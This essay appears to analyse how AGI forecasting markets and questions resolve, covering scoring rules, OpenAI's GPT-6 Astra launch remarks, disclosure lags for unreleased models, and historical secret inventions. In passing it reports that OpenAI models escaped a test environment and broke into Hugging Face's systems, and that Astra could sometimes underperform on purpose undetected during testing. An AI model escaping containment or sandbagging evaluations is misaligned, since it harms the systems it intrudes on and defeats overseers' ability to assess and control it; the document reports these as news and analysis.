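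Lower scores are much less informative about a system. GPT-5's total is 57 or 58, and a system could reach that total with full marks in five abilities and weak results in the rest, or moderate results in all ten. If one or two abilities prove much harder than the rest, the total could stall at 85 or 90 for a long time, even though forecasters who extrapolate from GPT-4's 27 and GPT-5's 57 might put the threshold only a year or two away.

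Sarma and colleagues give GPT-5's score as 57%, while the Manifold market gives it as 58%. A one-point difference doesn't matter at that level, but it would at 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a large collection of tasks instead of a fixed dataset, and say that the tasks "can be manually assessed by anyone", using the best tests available at the time. The lack of a fixed dataset makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but it also means that two careful graders could put the same system on different sides of the threshold.

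Under this rule, the recorded date is the day the system became available. If Larkfield put its system on sale in November 2030 and a grader gave it 96% in January 2031, the recorded date would be in November 2030. If the grader finished in June 2031 instead, the six months would have expired and the November release would not count, although nothing about the system had changed. A system that Larkfield used only internally would not count.

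Someone also has to calculate the AGI Score for each new model. The market cites scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but Astra came out more than a year after GPT-5. Astra's published results cannot replace an AGI Score because they cover too few of the ten abilities. Its near-perfect results are on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games, which mainly test two of the abilities. Even full marks in both abilities would contribute only 20 points.

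A score of 96% would not establish AGI in the charter's sense either. The score leaves out physical skills and specialised economic know-how, and its authors say that it does not directly predict automation. But of the three resolvers, only a grader does work that another person could repeat.

### Did OpenAI announce AGI on 3 September 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on that day, and Brockman closed his briefing to reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

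His other remarks were vaguer. According to Forlini, he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he once expected, and that it would be reasonable to call this model the first AGI. ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, quotes him as expecting people to look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and possibly to this model. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site, in which he was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

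OpenAI's written material was more restrained. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials.

The result depends on which rule a resolver applies:

| Question | Deciding words | Do the remarks qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | "OpenAI announces", with OpenAI as the source | Probably not |
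| Kalshi, any company | A company "officially announces" | No |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | The company or an "official representative" announces | Disputable, but probably not |
| Manifold, OpenAI in 2025 | The company or "a top OpenAI executive" claims | Yes, if he had made them in 2025 |
| Microsoft contract, October 2025 terms | OpenAI declares and the panel verifies | No |

Polymarket's rule is the hardest to apply. Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder and was speaking at the company's own briefing, so he was surely an official representative. It is less clear whether he announced anything. "For me personally" introduces an opinion, and a company announcing that it had created AGI would not usually ask readers to make up their own minds. He also did not give a formal declaration when asked directly for one.

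A trader on the other side could point to the second source, credible reporting. Constantin's headline says that Brockman "says AGI has arrived", and her article, citing the Washington Post, reports that he told journalists Astra qualifies. Axios and Forlini were more careful, and Business Standard separated his remarks from the company's position. That looks more like a consensus that Brockman believes AGI has arrived than a consensus that OpenAI has announced it. No is the better reading, but it would not be absurd for UMA's voters to choose yes.

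Kalshi's contract applies the word "official" to the announcement itself, so Brockman's job title is less help. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, which was much blunter than anything Brockman said. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* explains that he was referring to Astra, which is another company's model, and a sensible resolver would not treat a supplier's congratulations as the builder's announcement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", though Kalshi's rule doesn't require either.

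The looser wording comes from *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a Manifold market that names Brockman as an example of an executive whose claim would count. Its deadline passed eight months before the briefing. One commenter thought the reported $100 billion test probably put a declaration a few years away, and another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI for the market to resolve to yes. The market and the Microsoft contract had separate rules, so OpenAI could be free to claim AGI publicly even if the contract barred it from declaring AGI to Microsoft.

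In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the undefined question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could run. But at the briefing, he left the definition of AGI to his audience.

### What the prices showed afterwards

Traders did not treat the briefing as an announcement. Around 21 September, eighteen days later, an aggregator's copy of Kalshi's any-company contract listed an announcement before October 2026 at 3 cents and one before 2027 at 12 cents. If traders had believed that Brockman's remarks met the rule, both prices would have been close to a dollar.

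Taken at face value, those figures imply a 9% chance of an official announcement between October and December. The difference between "officially announces" and "a top executive claims" was therefore worth almost the contract's full value. Readers who saw only the price might have concluded that traders thought AGI was unlikely to exist by the end of the year, but a trader who fully agreed with Brockman could still have sold at 12 cents.

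Polymarket's contract traded at about 12 or 13 cents in June, before the briefing. It cannot properly resolve to no before its deadline at the end of December. A more explicit statement from anyone senior at OpenAI would restart the argument.

In the same aggregator's copy of Kalshi's prices, some later deadlines were priced below earlier ones. Those prices cannot all be probabilities, because an announcement before 2029 is also an announcement before 2030. In a busy market, traders would remove the inconsistency by buying yes on the later deadline and no on the earlier one.

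Suppose, for example, that yes costs 30 cents for "before 2029" and 25 cents for "before 2030". A trader buys yes on the later deadline for 25 cents and no on the earlier one for 70 cents, for a total of 95 cents.

| When the announcement comes | No on "before 2029" pays | Yes on "before 2030" pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| During 2029 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| In 2030 or later, or never | $1 | $0 | $1 |

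The trader gets at least a dollar back for 95 cents. Other traders would do the same, which would push up the price of the later deadline until the free profit disappeared.

The guaranteed profit requires someone willing to sell at the listed prices. A listed price is often only the price of the last trade, possibly from weeks earlier. If the cheapest yes share on the later deadline now costs 33 cents and a no share on the earlier one costs 74, the pair costs $1.07 and the profit is gone. The odd prices can then stay listed indefinitely because nobody can trade at them.

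Even a real gap may not be worth closing. A trader who makes five cents on 95, with the money possibly tied up from September 2026 until January 2029, earns about 2.3% a year before fees. If only 20 shares are for sale at that price, the total profit is one dollar.

AGI contracts can be that small. Struct's June copy of the Polymarket contract lists its 25 most recent trades, which covered six days and totaled about $276. The largest was for $104 and the smallest for 16 cents. One person with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price by several points, so a change of a cent or two in such a market isn't evidence that anyone has learned anything about AGI.

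### Reasons to claim AGI early, late or never

The builder knows more about its system than any outsider and also has the most at stake in the answer. Before April 2026, OpenAI had a direct financial reason to declare AGI early, since a successful declaration would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. The reported $100 billion profit test prevented an early declaration by setting a threshold the company was far from meeting. The panel replaced that test with an independent check, and the October 2025 terms reduced the reward for a declaration by spreading the payments over a longer period.

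Microsoft's interests were mixed. It would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue on the day the panel agreed that AGI existed. But it also owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion, which a verified AGI could have made much more valuable. Neither company could judge the question impartially, which is a good reason to appoint a panel.

The April amendment removed most of the reward for formally declaring AGI and made informal claims safer. In 2025, an executive who mused about having reached AGI was commenting on a term still in force in a contract worth billions of dollars. By September 2026, Brockman could say the same thing to reporters without affecting what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

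Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amendment and the briefing, and notes that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March and filed confidentially in June to go public. A company in that position benefits from headlines about AGI. But the newsletter concedes that the sequence does not prove a motive, and an obvious innocent explanation is that OpenAI had just released its strongest model. The order of events shows only that OpenAI no longer had much to lose by making the claim.

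A formal claim would still cause problems for OpenAI. Investors, journalists and regulators would ask how Astra meets the charter's definition, which the launch materials did not explain. Tech Trenches points out that they omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the closest thing the company has to a test of the charter's wording. A good score would not have proved the claim, because GDPval tests one-off tasks rather than whole jobs, but without a score there is even less to check. The timing was also awkward for a formal claim to have built a machine as capable as a person, because the launch came only weeks after the news that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Siegler thought that even an informal claim would feed a growing public backlash against AI.

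OpenAI may therefore never make the announcement that Kalshi's contract requires. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" days before the briefing, according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*. If OpenAI kept releasing more capable systems without declaring any of them AGI, the contract would resolve to no at every deadline, whatever those systems could do.

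## How long can a system exist before the public knows of it?

The disclosure lag is the time from a system's development date to its public date. For Larkfield, the invented laboratory, it was eight months, from March to November 2030. The lag may be short even if the company never announces the system, because a leak or an outside evaluator can end it. Nobody can measure the lag for AGI yet, but for several recent models, dates published by developers and journalists show a lag of a few weeks to about seven months.

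### From training to announcement

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model showed signs during training that it would be unusually capable. Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's computer systems, so staff reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before giving employees wide access. Anthropic had not done such a review for any earlier model. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

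Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Such a model can help attackers as well as defenders, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software. It announced this on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

By then the public had already heard of the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explains that a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software had made uploaded files public, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts of the announcement. Fortune broke the story, and by 27 March Anthropic had confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change".

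The end of a lag is usually easier to date than the beginning. Anthropic saves copies of a model at various points in training, and a copy from before 24 February may already have had most of Mythos's abilities. In that case the lag was longer than 42 days. But the early version that staff received may have been weaker than the final one, which would make the lag shorter.

### Measured lags

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and launched it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It spent those months testing and adjusting the model. For the last five weeks before launch, some members of the public were using GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had built it into the new chatbot in its Bing search engine and confirmed this only on launch day.

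Three more cases come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its 5 November 2026 report on the speed of Anthropic's research mentioned several models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their codenames and the month each finished training.

OpenAI has also discussed models before releasing them, but it does not appear to have published their training dates. On 7 August 2026, four weeks before GPT-6 Astra launched, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in the model. In September, OpenAI claimed a mathematical result by another unreleased model, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts that the same model had written.

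| System | Earliest known date inside the company | First public sign | Gap | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, training ended | 14 March 2023 | 28–32 weeks | 14 March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, internal use began | 27 March 2026 at the latest | About 4 weeks | 7 April 2026, to selected partners |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026, training ended | 5 November 2026 | 14–18 weeks | Unreleased on 5 November |
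| Anthropic's Model 3 | August–September 2026, training ended | 5 November 2026 | 5–14 weeks | Unreleased on 5 November |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September–October 2026, training ended | 5 November 2026 | 1–9 weeks | Unreleased on 5 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | 7 August 2026 at the latest | Unknown | 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | September 2026 | Unknown | Unreleased on 6 October |

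The table cannot include systems that are still secret, so an average of its gaps would underestimate the typical gap, since the longest ones may not have ended. The public learned of Anthropic's three models when it did because METR happened to be studying the company, and might otherwise still not know about them.

METR also mentioned an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released. It may be the early version of Claude that Anthropic trained in spring 2022, chose to use for safety research instead of releasing, and described publicly in March 2023. If so, the public learned of it after about a year; otherwise the lag could be four years.

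### Known but unreleased

The disclosure lag can end long before a system is released. *Claude Mythos*, a post by the blogger thezvi, compares Mythos with GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, with test results and a small version that anyone could download, but did not release the full model until November. During those nine months, the public had good evidence that the full model existed but could not use it.

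Sometimes the public learns of a model but has little evidence of what it can do. The Decoder's article on the Mythos leak mentions an OpenAI model codenamed Spud, which had finished pretraining, the long first stage of training. The only evidence of its ability was that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised his staff a large improvement. According to the leaked drafts, Mythos scored dramatically higher than Anthropic's previous best model, but the company did not publish the detailed results until 7 April. The Metaculus rule uses the first public report that describes the system and its capabilities, so a resolver who followed it could choose the date of the leak, while one who wanted good evidence would choose 7 April.

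The public date is even harder to identify for Models 2, 3 and 4. Outsiders know roughly when training ended and how quickly Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. If one of these models met a definition of AGI, outsiders probably could not establish that from the published report.

### The builder may not know either

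A company may also be wrong about what its own system can do. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. As Business Standard explains, the only difference was how much of its own reasoning Astra could keep between moves.

Suppose a definition of AGI required a score of 90% on a test like this. A company that ran its model only with the standard software would conclude that the model had failed. If its engineers wrote software six months later that preserved more of the model's reasoning, and the model then passed, two development dates would be defensible. One is the day training ended, because the model itself didn't change afterwards. The other is the day the engineers finished the software, because no working system could have passed before then.

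The second date fits better if the question is about a "system". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, treats a system as the model together with things such as its prompts and the databases it can search, because these strongly affect what the system can do.

Even a short addition to a prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Customers could already use that model, so any of them could have got the higher accuracy by adding that sentence.

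Tests can also miss an ability if a model performs badly on purpose. Business Standard reports that Astra could sometimes do this undetected when OpenAI tested it under adversarial conditions. A builder that relied on such a test could give its own system too late a date.

Builders also overestimate their systems. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's account of the first weeks of internal use, when several employee claims that Mythos had independently made a major research contribution did not hold up on closer inspection. If a company made the same mistake about AGI, its recognition date would be wrong, and it might announce AGI before any system qualified.

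### Reasons to keep a system secret

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first, and some never to leave the company. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company gains a lot from a system that can do their work. The system also helps the company build a better one, which increases its lead over competitors. The company may then release less to the public to protect that lead.

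METR's findings support the first part of this argument. It estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

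But a company can use a model for research and sell it at the same time. Secrecy is an advantage only if a release would help competitors, or if serving customers would take up chips that researchers need. Both are plausible. Competitors can use a released model in their own research, and news that something is possible may encourage them to try it. Faster progress also makes each month of secrecy more valuable. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a four-month lag hides as much progress as an eight-month lag used to.

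According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions in METR's report. He said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that they could have shown other developers how to go faster. These are stronger reasons to hide methods than to hide that a system exists, and Anthropic did let METR disclose that it had unreleased models.

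Security can also be a reason to limit access without hiding the system. Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the general public because of its hacking ability, giving it instead to organisations that could use it to fix software. A company that feared theft might prefer to say nothing, since thieves would learn from an announcement what to look for.

### Reasons secrets come out

If many employees are going to use a system, they all need to know about it. Anthropic says it removed some passages from the public version of its report on the risks of Mythos but shared them broadly with its technical staff and with some outside reviewers. Any of these people could leak information, and leaks can also happen without anyone breaking a promise, as the Mythos leak did.

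A system can also attract attention by acting outside the company, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. But an outsider who notices an intrusion still has to work out which model was responsible and what else it can do.

Companies have a financial reason to release their best models. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, cites a prospectus in which Anthropic reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about half of it from the last three. A company that earns this much from its models would lose a lot of revenue by withholding a much better one for years. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and American securities law generally requires companies to tell buyers about facts that matter to the investment. A working AGI would presumably be such a fact, although a company could argue that it was still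 checking the result.

Employees can also bet on what they know. The Information once found that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. If a yes share costs 12 cents, an employee who knows that an announcement is coming can buy shares, in violation of the exchange's rules, and collect a dollar for each. The purchases push up the price, which may alert other people, though they cannot easily tell an insider from an optimist.

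Insider betting is less likely to expose a system that the company plans to keep secret. An employee who knows that AGI exists, and that the company will not announce it before the deadline, would profit by buying no, which pushes down the price of yes. Someone who treated that price as the probability that AGI exists would become less confident even as evidence for it accumulated inside the company.

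A competitor's announcement can also end the lag. Calder, the second invented company, had AGI in January 2030 and kept it secret for 16 months. But the disclosure lag for the first AGI was only ten months, because the public learned that AGI existed from Larkfield's announcement in November 2030. A company a few months ahead of its competitors cannot extend the lag by many years on its own.

### What the law requires

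California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model, one trained with a very large amount of computing power, before or when it deploys the model. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the public report. But the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

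These summaries are not public, so officials may learn about a system from them while the disclosure lag continues. Companies also do not have to say in them whether a system is AGI. A company could describe the risk that a model might help with a cyberattack without saying how well the model does most other work.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. The notice can come before a release, but it goes to the Commission rather than to the public. Passing the threshold also does not show that a model is AGI, since GPT-4 probably passed it in 2022.

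Most of the Act's other duties for these models begin when a company places one on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is less clear how the duty to notify applies to a model that a company never intends to sell in Europe.

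*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly describes current regulation as requiring little disclosure of internal use, with most duties beginning at external release. Stix and colleagues had earlier reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public release. SB 53, which came later, defines the term too narrowly for that reading to apply to its public reports.

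Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a system card before deploying a system internally, and share the card with selected staff and government agencies. If companies did this, governments would learn of an AGI earlier, but the public date might not change.

### Evaluators inside the company

Companies also publish risk reports, partly under their own policies, but these can quickly become outdated. The most capable model in Anthropic's February 2026 report was Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic began using the much stronger Mythos internally that month. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

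On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks.

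Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's staff can discuss most subjects with METR's team, but not customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. If METR concluded that an internal model was AGI, Anthropic apparently could not stop it from publishing that conclusion.

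METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Organisations at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. Access also depends on Anthropic's consent, and METR cannot see a system that another company is keeping secret.

METR produced its November report under a separate agreement that gave Anthropic more control. Its researchers worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the strongest evidence from a report of about 100 pages.

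The report still gives some idea of how much the public was missing. When Anthropic released its Haiku 5.5 model, it published an estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible. Infobae attributes the difference to the inclusion of unreleased models. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

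Some specialists were further off. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. If people who study these companies closely can underestimate their progress this much, they could also miss the month in which one of the companies built an AGI.

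### Secret inventions

Governments have kept some inventions secret for decades. In public-key cryptography, anyone may see the key used to encrypt a message, but only the recipient has the second key needed to read it. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed that this was possible in a January 1970 paper, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea independently in 1976. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's paper.

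A resolver asked in 1980 when the method was invented would have answered 1976, which was six years too late. The GCHQ disclosure changed the record of who was first and when, but the public had known since 1976 that the method existed. An AGI would be harder to hide for so long, because a leading AI model requires large data centres and many staff, while Ellis and Cocks needed only paper and a few colleagues. GCHQ also had no customers or investors to satisfy.

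The engineer Tommy Flowers built Colossus, an electronic machine, to help break German ciphers. It began operating at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in early 1944. The American government unveiled its ENIAC computer in February 1946, and many people came to see it as the first electronic computer. Britain released photographs of Colossus only in 1975, more than 31 years after it began operating.

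In 1973, an American judge ruled in a patent case that the ENIAC's designers did not invent the electronic digital computer but took the idea from John Atanasoff. The judge decided without evidence about Colossus. That evidence probably would not have changed the ruling, because Atanasoff's machine was older, but a resolver who names the first AGI could similarly lack evidence about a secret system. Which computer counts as the first also depends on the definition. Colossus was built for a particular kind of codebreaking, while the ENIAC could be set up for many kinds of calculation, so people can still call the ENIAC the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison with AGI is weakest on motive. Britain wanted to protect its codebreaking methods and had no plan to sell the machines, whereas an AI company normally wants customers.

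The first test of a nuclear weapon, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The army told local people that an ammunition store had exploded. The United States revealed the bomb only 21 days after the test, on 6 August, after using one on Hiroshima. The project had kept its purpose from the public for years while employing more than 100,000 people, although spies had told the Soviet Union. Most workers did not know what they were building, which would be harder to arrange with a general AI system that employees use every day.

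No later disclosure has changed the date of the first nuclear explosion. The scientists at Trinity knew within seconds that the bomb had worked, while the builder of an AGI might need months of tests to recognise what it had built. Using a bomb in war also makes it public, but a company could use an AGI for its own research every day with little visible effect outside the company.

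## Can the publicly known date come before the system exists?

GCHQ's cryptography, Colossus and the atomic bomb all existed before the public knew of them. The public can't know that something exists before it does, in the ordinary sense of "know". But a forecasting question records whatever date its resolver enters, and that date can fall before the first AGI exists.

### The argument from the meaning of "known"

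The argument has three premises:

1. People can know that something is true only if it is true.
2. On the public date, the public learns that a system meeting the definition already exists, not that one is on its way.
3. The development date and the public date use the same definition of AGI.

Suppose the public knows on 14 November 2030 that Larkfield's system is an AGI. Then the system is an AGI on that day. The development date is the first day this was true, so it is 14 November or earlier. The disclosure lag could be zero if a company finished its system in public, but it can't be negative. The same reasoning applies to the world's first AGI. If the public knows of any AGI, that AGI exists, and the first is at least as old as that one.

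Most philosophers accept premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* illustrates it with the 2016 American presidential election. Many people were confident that Hillary Clinton would win, and some might have said they knew it, but nobody did, because she lost. The philosopher Allan Hazlett disagrees because of how people talk. One of his examples in the encyclopedia is "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", said of the years before two Australian doctors showed that bacteria were usually responsible. The sentence sounds natural although the belief was false. Most philosophers treat such sentences as exaggerations. If Hazlett is right, "publicly known" can mean little more than "widely and confidently believed", and people can believe an AGI exists before one does.

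Knowing of a planned system would not be enough to resolve the weak Metaculus question, although its original title ended with "publicly known of". That phrase raises a problem for premise 2 because people can know of something before it is finished. They knew of the Channel Tunnel from its plans for years before anyone could travel through it, and an AI company can make a model famous while still training it. But in the same title Metaculus asked for a system that somebody had already devised and tested, and its criteria required either a direct demonstration or a statement by the developers about an "existing system".

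On the public date, the public has good evidence that an AGI exists, which is weaker than knowing that one does. Forged test records might convince every competent outsider that Larkfield had an AGI when it had none. The argument therefore rules out a public date before the system exists only if misleading evidence does not count, and outsiders may not discover until later that the evidence was misleading.

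The recorded date can come before any system meets the criteria. Both Metaculus questions use the date of a system "subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria", and the people who judge it can be wrong.

### A false claim that people accept

A premature announcement is a public claim that AGI exists, made when no system meets the definition. Physics had a similar case in 1989. On 23 March, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, in a glass vessel at room temperature. Their main evidence was that the apparatus gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and failed, and some that had reported success withdrew their results. In November, a panel set up by the US Department of Energy found no convincing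 evidence of a new source of energy.

Suppose a forecasting question had asked when a laboratory would first achieve cold fusion, and had accepted a confident and credible statement by the experimenters as sufficient evidence. Fleischmann was a respected electrochemist, and Utah's legislature voted $5 million for cold fusion research within weeks of the announcement on 23 March 1989. A resolver who ruled in early April could have entered that date, even though nobody has confirmed that the effect exists more than 37 years later.

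Both Metaculus questions accept such a statement from a system's developers, and the strong question can also resolve by a committee vote, according to Manifold's copy of the rules. The committee is the question's author and two AI experts he chooses, so two people could settle the date by majority. The original rules for the weak question called for a similar vote only if people disputed whether a system qualified.

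The risk of a premature announcement depends on how readily companies make false claims. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of having built an AGI, a 60% chance of announcing it if it has, and a 5% chance of claiming one if it hasn't. Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 would have an AGI and 60 of those would announce it, while 45 of the other 900 would make a false claim. So 45 of the 105 announcements, or 43%, would be premature, even though companies without an AGI rarely claim to have one. These figures are invented, but they show why a resolver needs test results as well as a statement.

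A premature announcement does not refute the argument. The public believes that an AGI exists but doesn't know it, because the belief is false, and the recorded date is a mistake. Metaculus can correct mistakes, but under its rule about the information available at the time, it may keep a ruling that was reasonable when the resolver made it.

A false claim can also lead to a date that is too late. Suppose that Larkfield's announcement in November 2030 was a fraud, but Calder had kept an AGI secret since January. A question that recorded Larkfield's announcement would give a date ten months after the first AGI. The public would believe, on apparently good evidence, that an AGI existed, and would be right by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published two examples in 1963. In an older example, from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara in about 770, thirsty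 travellers see a mirage and then happen to find real water under a rock at the same spot. Most philosophers deny that such lucky beliefs are knowledge.

### Meeting the criteria without being AGI

A system can also legitimately pass the tests in a forecasting question and still not be what most people mean by AGI. Something similar happened with the Turing test in June 2014, when the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute text conversations that it was human. The university announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

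The 30% pass mark came from a 1950 paper in which Alan Turing predicted that, in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. Turing was forecasting how well machines would do, not claiming that a machine that did this well could think. The chatbot's character also gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Critics quickly objected that the result reflected the character more than machine intelligence.

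June 2014 could have been a fair answer to a question about when a program would fool 30% of judges for five minutes, but not to one about when a machine would converse as well as a person. The argument holds for either question as long as the same standard applies to both dates. The public date seems to come first only if someone takes it from the easier question and the development date from the harder one, which premise 3 rules out.

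Eugene Goostman would have had little chance in the strong question's two-hour test. But a system could probably do all four of that question's tasks without being able to learn a new job over several months, because none of them requires this. The small Manifold market on whether the question is too weak is in effect a bet on this. Its creator worried that a "rigid model" that can't develop new abilities for itself might meet Metaculus's criteria.

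The market resolves when the Metaculus question does. It resolves to no, meaning the question was not too weak, if the creator is comfortable calling the successful system AGI, and to yes if that seems absurd to him. As a rough guide, he will consider whether a fundamental limitation keeps the system from other tasks, such as running a company or developing medicines, or whether it only needs more computing power and resources. If he is unsure, he may cancel the market or resolve it to a percentage, probably the average answer from a couple of AI safety researchers he likes.

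A copy of the Manifold market from April 2026 shows a price of 76%. Because the market can resolve to a percentage, that price does not necessarily mean a 76% chance of a yes. Traders who expected a 60% chance of a full yes and a 40% chance of a resolution at 40% would arrive at the same price, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. Only seven traders had bet, using small amounts of the site's play money, so one or two people may have set the price, and it is weak evidence of what forecasters in general think.

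The answer may also depend on how long the Metaculus question stays open. A system that a company builds specifically to pass the four tasks in 2028 might do little else. If nobody runs the tests until 2040, the first system to take them may be far more capable than they require, and the creator would presumably be comfortable calling it AGI under the same criteria.

### Adding up different systems

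According to Blockchain.News's summary, Ethan Mollick credits three of the weak question's tasks to three different models: GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If a specialised program then explored all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, someone could count the last task as done and declare that weakly general AI had arrived.

The mistake is to confuse "for every task, some system can do it" with "some system can do every task." The second implies the first, but the first can be true without the second, just as a relay team can cover a marathon even if no member can run one alone.

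The combined date can therefore never be later than the date for a single system, and it may be much earlier. If different systems first do the four tasks in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2027, and one system first does all four in 2029, the combined date is 2027, two years before a qualifying system exists.

For the first three tasks, the shortcut may be harmless in practice. GPT-4.5 is later and generally stronger than GPT-3 or GPT-4, so it could probably do their tasks too, leaving aside the limit on SAT papers in its training data. The game is different because a program that can explore its pyramid may be unable to read a sentence.

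The question requires one unified system, so a resolver who added together four achievements by separate systems would be breaking its rules. The public would know of the four achievements, but not of a single system that could do them all. The recorded date would come before the system existed because someone had made an error, as with cold fusion.

### A launch before the ability

A ceremony can put an early date on an achievement, as the human genome shows. On 26 June 2000, President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair celebrated the work of two rival projects to read human DNA, one public and one run by the company Celera. The White House's carefully worded *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey of the Entire Human Genome* (2000) described an "initial sequencing" and said the sequence was "only the first step in the full decoding of the genome".

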